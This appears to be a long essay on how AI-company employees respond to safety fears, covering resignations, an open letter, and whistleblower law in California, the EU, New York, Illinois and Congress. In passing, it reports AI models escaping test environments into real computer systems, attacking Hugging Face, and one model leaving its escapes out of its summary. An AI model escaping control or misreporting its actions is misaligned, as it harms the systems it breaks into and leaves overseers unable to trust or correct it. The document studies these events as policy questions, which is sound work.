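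Hubinger agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about the company. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", although it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Marks, who leads a team working on how to oversee AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees tend to be the most concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers can nudge models towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them.

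These replies made Coxon's warning harder to dismiss. He had spent only four months at Anthropic and was not a safety specialist, while Hubinger and Marks knew the state of safety research there as well as almost anyone. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

There's no sign that Anthropic punished either of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. This speaks well of the company, but it also means Hubinger and Marks were not defying their management. They had warned about a danger that Amodei already acknowledged, which is easier than opposing a particular training run he wants.

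### The letter from employees

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later more than 1,300. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta.

The signatories argued that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Any company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

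The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign. Someone who considers a slowdown premature may still want the option of one. The letter also leaves out the words "pause" and "extinction". Joshua Achiam, who had objected to the disclosure terms of the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, signed this one.

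Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they opened a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option to *stop*. Mowshowitz sympathised but thought that "stop" would have lost many signatures. He's probably right, and a broad letter was more useful here than a blunt one, because there were already blunt warnings but no broad agreement across rival companies.

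John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish common knowledge, which means that everybody knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer who privately wants a coordinated slowdown may assume that her counterparts at other companies would never accept one. If she's wrong, she can learn that from a public list of names, and her counterparts can see that she has signed too.

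Most of the laboratories' employees did not sign the letter. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough, and many employees don't do research or may never have seen the letter. There were no signatures from Elon Musk's xAI, which matters because a slowdown is less attractive to the other companies if a competitor won't join it.

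### A failed campaign at Google DeepMind

An employee risks little by signing a letter that her chief executive has also signed. Earlier in 2026, Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, had asked his colleagues to risk much more. His campaign concerned military use and surveillance, not loss of control, but it shows how employees respond when management wants the opposite of what a campaign asks for.

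Turner says he first tried to stop Google from supplying American immigration agencies. He then tried to prevent a deal that would let the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful purpose. He thought Google could withstand a hundred ordinary engineers quitting, but not the loss of a few people it couldn't replace, so he addressed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean did publicly sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over similar limits.

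Nearly all the senior people Turner asked to act, inside and outside Google, declined. The policy staff assessing his proposal never gave him a verdict. In April more than 600 employees signed another letter, this one opposing classified contracts, but Google made the deal anyway. The contract discourages using its AI for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful military decisions. Turner knew of only one other person who left over the deal.

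He infers from these weak terms that nobody with real leverage threatened to resign. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. People make such threats in private, and the Pentagon might have rejected stronger terms whatever Google's staff did. The gap between the hundreds who signed and the two who left is easier to interpret. Most people who object to something their employer does will sign an objection, but very few will give up their jobs.

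Turner also saw a weakness in any plan that depends on several important people threatening to leave together. The company can offer a few of them large bonuses to stay. Once some accept, the rest doubt that leaving would achieve anything, and the threat fails.

### What changed, and what the incidents had already changed

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" within about a day. The letter put little pressure on them, since leaders of both companies had signed it. Anthropic also pointed to research on self-improving AI that it had published the month before. The letter asked for government action, so endorsing it committed neither company to anything.

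A reader of Mowshowitz's post commented that open letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023, and compared this letter to the physicists' unsuccessful protest against nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters extremely useful, because officials know they can't judge the subject themselves and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. The second reader has a point, and Szilard's case doesn't refute it. Groves could keep Szilard's petition from Truman because it was secret, whereas this letter is public and officials in Washington can read it.

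The pauses in training and testing owed more to the summer's security incidents than to the letter, and the companies would probably have paused without it. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Nolan writes that the companies paused training "partly in response" to staff concern, and the letter may well have made it easier for managers to defend a pause. But the letter didn't ask companies to pause, and by the day after its publication Altman had said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted work so it could fix its problems.

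Coxon cannot have caused those pauses, because he resigned after them. But he did draw a lot of attention to the danger. Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views of his post within two days. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, while members considered a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

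Within days of the post, the leaders of rival AI companies agreed it was time to slow down. But President Trump said a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

The post would probably not have had this effect a year earlier. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other people had said much the same before. The message was more believable once two companies had admitted that their models were breaking into other organisations' systems. Days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also said that AI was entering a scary and uncontrollable phase. Coxon therefore seems to have sped up and publicised a change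 of mood that the break-ins had started.

Coxon says he decided on his own to quit, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who told him he was right. Researchers at safety groups quickly spread his statements. Some AI enthusiasts see his exit as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. The support he received doesn't amount to a plot, but a less well-connected engineer shouldn't expect a resignation to reach as many people.

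The letter and the post also contained different requests. Fortune's reporter complained that warnings like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon did urge his colleagues to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports. The letter set out a definite task for the government, but reached far fewer people than the post.

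By early December company leaders had moved closer to what the signatories wanted. Amodei had published an essay on pacing AI development in September and then a second, which Mowshowitz (2026) examines in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei proposed that American law require risk assessments, independent testing, and outside evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's. He also wanted a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and a way to pace the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI had agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators. It also suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text. In late November some senators called for action on AI (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

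Development continued anyway. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, a month after the letter. In the autumn OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. Together, the protests and incidents had made slowing down a respectable policy, but they had not produced a lasting slowdown.

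### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can *exit*, by leaving or buying elsewhere, or use *voice*, by trying to change it through complaints, petitions or votes. Exit hurts the organisation without showing managers what is wrong. People who use voice can explain the problem, but managers can ignore them.

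Hirschman's exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) affect each other. An organisation is more likely to heed complaints from people who could credibly leave. But if leaving is easy, those who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, makes people slower to leave and so more likely to speak up.

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in silence, which was exit without voice. Hubinger and Marks spoke up but stayed, and "Pacing the Frontier" was also voice without exit. Turner tried to strengthen the voice of Google's staff by adding a threat of exit. Coxon left to be heard, and his exit and his colleagues' voice strengthened each other. His departure gave Hubinger an occasion to publish his estimate, which he might not have had otherwise. Hubinger and Marks were still at Anthropic, and without them nobody with their authority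 could have confirmed from inside that Coxon's fears were ordinary there.

Hirschman also noticed that nobody can completely leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. A customer who stops buying a bad car is rid of it, but Coxon is as exposed to a catastrophe as he was while working at Anthropic, so he has as much reason as before to try to influence the company.

People can influence a company even by choosing not to join it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few recruits have named it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

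Exit is harder to use against an industry than against a single company. An engineer might be willing to leave if many people at rival companies left too, but not if her departure would only help a less careful competitor. If thousands of engineers reason this way, they may all stay even though they would prefer to leave together. A public list of names can show them how many others are worried, and it would show more if the signatories also stated what they would do if governments failed to act.

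### The case for staying

In *Debate*, a forum exchange about whether it is ethical to work at an AI company, Ben and Lawrence argued sides chosen at random, so the arguments may not be their own views. Ben, defending the work, argued that it can be right for someone with a concrete idea of how their work might prevent a catastrophe, even if the idea has only a 10% chance of succeeding. Lawrence replied that very few people who join have such an idea, and that people keep mentioning Kokotajlo because there are so few successful examples. Kokotajlo had most of his influence by leaving. But Lawrence may have underestimated quieter successes, such as Saunders and his colleagues persuading OpenAI not to release models with "Critical" risks.

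Many employees at Anthropic argue that if careful people refuse to work for the most careful company, a less careful one will take the lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster by competing with them, and that it could set an example just as well from second place. Amodei answers that he wants to show the industry that responsible practices are possible, which does not mean rushing to build AI first. Anthropic seems to influence other companies' safety practices, but nobody has shown that this outweighs the pressure it adds to the race.

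People who stay can also see unreleased models and internal incidents, and can correct managers who play down a danger. This access helps only if they act on what they learn in time. An employee who expects to lose her access after one public warning has a reason to wait for clearer evidence. If the danger grows gradually, there may never be a single event that outsiders would recognise as proof. Senior staff will also tend to see the most sensitive information, so a junior engineer who stays mainly to keep watch may see little.

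The most practical argument for staying is that some safety research requires access to the inner workings of the newest models, or more computing power than outsiders can afford. Lawrence accepted this as an exception, if the company gives the researcher real academic freedom. Ben guessed that the companies employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and doubted that independent groups had room for them all. Lawrence pointed out that these groups struggle to hire, largely because the companies pay much more.

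Some safety work also makes AI more profitable. A model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, and the money pays for a more powerful successor. This objection is much weaker against work such as testing whether a model will escape its sandbox. Researchers can also leave a company and keep doing this kind of work. Joe Benton, who was on Coxon's mathematics olympiad team, left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August. If companies give outside evaluators the access Amodei proposes, fewer researchers will need to work for those companies to do it.

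### The case for leaving

Coxon's own reason was complicity. It applies most directly to his work in pretraining, which makes models more capable whatever the researcher believes. A safety researcher who makes a dangerous project less dangerous is less clearly complicit in it. Coxon evidently thought safety researchers were complicit too, perhaps because the company can cite their work as a reason to keep racing. The obvious reply is that Anthropic would still race without that work, but with worse safeguards.

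This reply is reasonable for one researcher but worrying if everyone uses it, because a project could then depend largely on people who think it shouldn't exist. Ben proposed that such people supply less than about 5% of an organisation's resources. The exact number is arbitrary, and people can worry about a project without opposing it. But if Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, Anthropic depends heavily on people who fear what it is building.

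Safety researchers may also lend a company credibility. Their presence could easily reassure a legislator who assumes they would leave if the danger were real. She would find it hard to ignore if they all resigned together. Those who stay can avoid much of this problem by saying openly what they think, as Hubinger did, but a company can stop approving interviews with researchers who embarrass it. Critics also suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. Coxon could answer that suspicion better than any current employee because he had given up his unvested equity.

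People who stay may slowly lose their independence, and this danger is harder to guard against because they may not notice it happening. Their pay, friendships and reputation depend on the company, and many own part of it. In September Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation might approach $2 trillion when it went public. Lawrence argued that companies tend to hire agreeable people, and that few employees commit in advance to leaving in particular circumstances and even fewer keep that commitment.

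Ben suggested that a person joining an AI company should publish their limits beforehand and meet three trusted outsiders every quarter. If two of the three told them to quit, they would have to. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this, or that a company would hire anyone who did. The arrangement would still be worth trying, because outsiders can judge the company's conduct without risking their salaries. People who leave can lose their independence too. Someone who has become famous for predicting a catastrophe has a strong reason to keep believing in it, and no longer sees the internal evidence that might change their mind.

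Hirschman recognised that the argument for staying gets stronger as an organisation becomes more dangerous, because that is when it most needs sensible people inside. An employee who always accepts this argument will never find a reason to leave. Hubinger has a good case for staying while Anthropic acts on his team's findings and lets him speak as freely as he did in September, but a much weaker one if either changes. Coxon's case for staying was weaker from the start, because his work mainly made the models more powerful and Anthropic could find someone else to do it.

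## What whistleblower law protects

Anthropic tolerated Hubinger's warning, but an employee with less tolerant managers may need legal protection. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that somebody has broken a rule. That is a problem for the safety engineer whose model escaped its test environment in a few runs and omitted the escapes from its summary, because nobody has clearly broken a rule. She thinks the next version might evade the company's control, and her manager disagrees. California has protected some engineers in her position since January 2026. European law protects her only if she can connect the danger to a breach of the EU's AI Act. A US federal bill would protect more people than California's law, but it was still pending in November 2026.

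### California's SB 53

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate the most powerful models. He then convened a group of experts to propose a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In September 2025 he signed the resulting law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the law concerns what these companies must publish about safety, but it also added a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code.

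The chapter protects a "covered employee", which California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. An engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour almost certainly qualifies, but one who works on pretraining, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, probably doesn't, even if both have read the same logs. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

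The engineer must have reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk makes the company's work a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The law is useful to her because the danger doesn't have to involve anything illegal. She also doesn't have to be right. The philosopher Michael Davis would say she has a duty to speak only if her belief is true, but a court applying SB 53 would ask whether she had good grounds for it.

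The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
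- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's logs are good evidence that a model might evade control, but to show that more than 50 people might be hurt, she also needs a plausible account of what an escaped model could do, such as disabling a hospital network. The harm described so far from the July attack on Hugging Face falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An employee who noticed the agents' message board in May would have had to argue that something much worse was foreseeable.

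The word "specific" may also be a problem, because she is mainly worried about a model that doesn't exist yet, and a company lawyer could call that speculation. She can strengthen her case by naming the planned training run, the safeguard that failed and the reason she expects a stronger model to get past the remaining safeguards.

### Has the company really broken no rule?

Before basing a report on the danger alone, the engineer should read her company's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish one and comply with it. The framework must cover internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If her company committed in its framework to stop training after an escape like the one in her logs, the next training run would break the law, and she could report that without proving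 anything about casualties. But companies write their own frameworks, and a violation is hard to show when the commitment is vague.

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The model that left its escape out of its summary may have done this. However, the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so the company may have nothing to report if that was the purpose of the engineer's test, but could be violating the law by not reporting if she was testing something else.

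### Where she can report in California, and what happens next

SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the engineer, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside researchers. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though any member of the public can report critical safety incidents to it. An engineer who wants to report a danger that involves no violation of law is safer writing to the Attorney General.

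Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. An engineer using this channel only has to believe in good faith that the danger exists. The company must update her every month on its investigation and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. This could have helped the two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring, since their complaint would have had to reach the board. But a quarterly report is little use if the training run starts next week, and if only four people have seen the logs, the company can easily guess who reported.

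If the company punishes her, she can sue. A court can issue a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees. SB 53 also forbids contracts that would stop her from making a protected report.

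Unlike David Lochridge, whose complaint to OSHA was about his dismissal, California's engineer can report the danger itself, but her report may still change nothing. The Attorney General can pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, though SB 53 gives no one the power to halt a training run. The fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply to large developers that break the transparency rules. If the company has complied with those rules, the Attorney General could agree with her report and still have no penalty to impose under SB 53.

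The public will find it hard to judge how well the law works, because employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year.

### The European Union

Suppose the engineer works in her company's Dublin office instead. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law.

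The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees in any role, contractors, former staff and job applicants, provided they learned of the breach through work. The engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the directive covers, so she is still protected if she makes an honest mistake about the law. She can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities.

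She can also go public if she has reported to the authorities and they haven't taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may present an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The directive gives a risk of irreversible damage as an example of such a danger, and an AI system that nobody can regain control of would seem to fit this well.

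She still has to be reporting a breach. The directive defines this as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the relevant EU rules, and it includes breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. If her manager has ignored the logs, she can argue that the company isn't assessing the risk as the law requires. But if the company has studied the logs, documented its reasoning and decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, she may only be disagreeing with it about how much risk to take, and the directive doesn't protect someone merely for reporting that a lawful decision is dangerous.

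The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under the EU's code, companies should manage risks throughout a model's development, but an engineer may still struggle to identify any breach if the company never intends to sell the model, as with the one that drove the Hugging Face attack.

If the directive does cover her report, it protects her strongly. Once she shows that she made the report and suffered harm at work, a court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and her employer has to justify its action. She also isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. European law gives her a better defence than California law does and protects reports to a wider audience, but it covers fewer kinds of danger.

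### New York and Illinois

In New York and Illinois, which have also passed laws on frontier AI safety, the engineer should look first at general employment law. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects a worker who tells a supervisor or public body about a practice she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers employees in any role, former employees and many independent contractors, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. She normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, unless she reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious.

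New York's law also protects workers who object to such a practice or refuse to take part in it. An engineer there who openly refused to set up a dangerous training run could therefore argue that her employer couldn't punish her, even if the run was legal. She would still have to persuade a court that her evidence showed a specific danger, and a few runs out of several hundred might not be enough.

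Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected workers who report similar dangers, and it requires only a good-faith belief. Its protection for refusing to participate is narrower, applying only to activities that the worker believes would break the law. An engineer in Illinois therefore has more protection for reporting a dangerous but lawful project than for refusing to work on it.

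California's SB 53 gives the engineer a way to report anonymously inside the company. But when the reported danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects fewer workers than New York's older and more general law does.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give workers nationwide similar rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic colleagues. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role or the size of the company, so a pretraining researcher who had already resigned would qualify.

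The bill protects people who report an "AI violation". This includes any breach of federal law in developing or using AI, and a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI *may* pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the engineer would only need to reasonably believe that what she reported met the definition. The main dispute would be over the word "appropriately". Her manager could say that his plan to patch the gaps as the team goes along is an appropriate response.

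The bill has a separate category for security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. That closely matches the subject of the memo about Chinese espionage that Leopold Aschenbrenner shared with OpenAI's board before the company fired him. The bill would probably have covered his memo, because it protects internal reports to anyone with authority to deal with the problem, but it wouldn't have covered the document he sent to outside researchers.

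Outside the company, the engineer could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Access to Congress matters because she may be reporting a danger that no existing agency has the power to regulate. The bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

If her employer retaliated, she would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it reached no final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. This option is valuable because the department can be slow. OSHA, which is part of it, hadn't begun investigating Lochridge's complaint after eight months. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and her employer couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

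Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year time limit, which applies only to the court case. For the first complaint, the bill borrows the procedures of an aviation law that allows only 90 days, so an engineer who waited for years might have missed that deadline. The bill also offers no financial reward, unlike the scheme for people who report securities fraud, so an engineer whom no AI company will hire again could win her case and still be much worse off.

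| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | New York's general law | Federal bill (not in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in any role, contractors, former staff, applicants | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| Can she report a lawful danger? | Yes, if it meets the catastrophic-risk threshold | Not unless it defeats the purpose of an EU rule | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately |
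| Who may receive the report? | Attorney General, federal authority, certain people in the company | Company, authorities, and sometimes the public | Supervisor or public body | Company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Main remedy | Court order, legal fees | Presumption of retaliation, compensation under national law | Reinstatement, lost pay and other damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

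### Why Congress hasn't passed it

The bill has broad support outside Congress. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the committee responsible for it, urging him to back it. Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains that this procedure is quick but that a single senator can stop it. Senators from both parties blocked several other bills this way before the autumn recess. The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November.

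A bill that fails to pass alone can still become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. But the defence bill was itself in trouble in 2026. The watchdog group POGO reports that the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, and that the Senate failed to bring its own to the floor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that negotiations were still under way on 1 December, with much of the effort on AI going into limits on chip exports to China. If Congress doesn't pass the whistleblower protections in some form before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to start again in a new Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers. The whistleblower bill may well survive the change, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats, but the new leaders haven't yet settled how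 they will handle AI.

Another federal proposal could weaken existing protections. The FRONTIER Act would set national safety rules for the most capable models, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the Act displaced all of SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower chapter, Californian engineers would lose that chapter's protections. This is less likely under a revision that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, was working on in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

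### Proving retaliation

Even an employee whose report the law covers must show a link between the report and what her employer did to her. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her concerns, and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. She denies the discrimination.

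Her first problem would be that SB 53 probably doesn't cover the danger. A chatbot can do very serious harm to children, but that harm is hard to describe as a single incident in which a model evades control, attacks a computer system or helps build a weapon. She would have a better chance under the federal bill if she could show that she reasonably saw a substantial danger to public health or safety and that the company failed to respond appropriately.

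If SB 53 did cover her, she would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, though it needn't have been the main reason. The short interval between her objection and the dismissal would help, but only to a limited extent. Raising objections is part of a safety executive's job, so a company that dismissed her for almost any reason would probably do so soon after one. She would also need other evidence, for instance that the people who fired her resented her opposition, or that the company had treated similar allegations against other staff more leniently.

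If she succeeded, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If a judge accepted that her objection played some part, but thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her regardless, she would win under SB 53, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing. She would lose if the law instead required her to prove that she would otherwise have kept her job. The federal bill borrows a similar rule from aviation law.

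The rule helps only if she can get past the first stage, and most of the evidence belongs to her employer. A dismissed employee usually loses access to her e-mail at once, and if she copied files beforehand, the company can accuse her of taking confidential material. A court can order the company to hand over its records, but she has to keep paying a lawyer until then. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, argue that almost no one can prove that the dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company learns from this what might happen to them. They may be right about the effect on staff, but their argument doesn't show that OpenAI's explanation is false. If OpenAI had acted properly, the same lack of evidence would make that hard to prove.

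An engineer who expects retaliation can prepare by reporting in writing, keeping a record of whom she told and when, and consulting a lawyer before she sends anything outside the company. These steps also make it easier for an honest employer to answer her. They protect her less against milder retaliation, such as being left out of meetings or given dull assignments, because a manager can nearly always give another reason for it.

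### What the laws leave unprotected

Much of what AI company employees did between 2024 and 2026 falls outside these laws. SB 53 wouldn't have protected Coxon's public post even if he had still been an employee, because he wrote it for the public and worked on pretraining. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee who sends safety concerns to an independent researcher, as Mikita Balesni of OpenAI did. The Right to Warn letter asked companies to tolerate public disclosure as a last resort, but of these laws only the EU directive offers anything similar.

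The law protects open refusal only in some cases. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, and New York's also covers refusal to take part in some activities that are dangerous but legal. SB 53 and the federal bill protect people who provide information. An engineer who reported her logs to the Attorney General and then refused to start the training run could therefore be protected for the report but not for the refusal. Open delay has the same problem. If starting the run without her approval would break her company's framework, she has a good legal argument. Otherwise, her manager can give the decision to someone else.

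An engineer can lawfully resign, but these laws don't compensate her for the salary and unvested equity she gives up. The federal bill would prohibit her former employer from blacklisting her for a protected report, but it wouldn't require a rival to hire her.

None of the laws protects a covert slowdown, and sabotage may lead to prosecution. The engineer can also lose protection she already has if she acts secretly. If she reports her logs properly but quietly spoils the training data, and the company finds out, it has a legitimate and independent reason to dismiss her, and the evidence of that reason that SB 53 requires it to produce.

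### The employers' case for limits

Companies have good reasons to object to a law that protects every disclosure. A report about how a model escaped may reveal an unfixed security flaw or a method that rivals could copy. The California Legislature accepted that publicizing employees' reports could threaten public safety, so it kept them out of public records and told officials to consider security and trade secrets before passing them on. These risks are a strong case for protecting reports to officials more readily than reports to the press.

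Employers can also argue that a danger should be serious and specific before the law protects an employee for reporting it. Training a new model always involves some risk, and staff will disagree about how much is acceptable. If any disagreement counted as whistleblowing, an employee who expected a bad performance review could file a safety report to become harder to dismiss. The strict burden of proof on employers strengthens this worry, because a company that was probably justified in firing someone may still lose in court. It is fair to ask for evidence of a particular danger in return for such strong protection.

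But a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion is a poor way to filter out weak reports, because it measures how bad the accident would be rather than how good the employee's evidence is. An engineer with excellent evidence that a model will kill 30 people has no protection for reporting the danger if it breaks no law, while one whose fear that a model will kill thousands is barely reasonable may be protected. New York's requirement of a substantial and specific danger seems better suited to filtering out weak reports.

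SB 53's restriction to safety staff has a similar weakness. Extending the law to all staff would protect the engineer who maintains the servers, who may be the first to notice that a model is using a server it shouldn't. It would add few frivolous cases, because an employee must already have reasonable cause for her belief. Employers might object that safety staff understand the risks best and that a salesperson could easily misread a log, but a salesperson who did so would usually fail that test.

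## Slowing the work on purpose: the German uranium project and a 2026 proposal

After the Second World War, several physicists who had studied nuclear fission for Nazi Germany claimed that they had never wanted Hitler to have an atomic bomb. In the strongest version of this claim, Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, deliberately slowed the work while appearing to serve the regime. If true, this would be the most important covert slowdown on record, but most historians doubt it. Around the start of March 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong urged OpenAI's staff to try something similar, and readers argued over whether this would be honest and whether it would do any good.

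### How far the German project got

The German army set up a research programme on nuclear energy in 1939 under Kurt Diebner, an explosives expert and Nazi Party member. According to The New York Review of Books, Diebner took over a physics institute in Berlin and told its Dutch director, Peter Debye, to do war work or leave the country, and Debye left. Heisenberg joined that autumn, along with his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission.

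A bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which builds up inside a working reactor. The Germans never had a useful amount of either. They tried to build a reactor from natural uranium and heavy water. Most of the heavy water came from a Norwegian plant that Allied saboteurs attacked. Their last attempt to get a reactor working failed in the spring of 1945. The historian David Cassidy notes, in his introduction to a wartime lecture by Heisenberg, that the Allies had a working reactor nearly two and a half years earlier.

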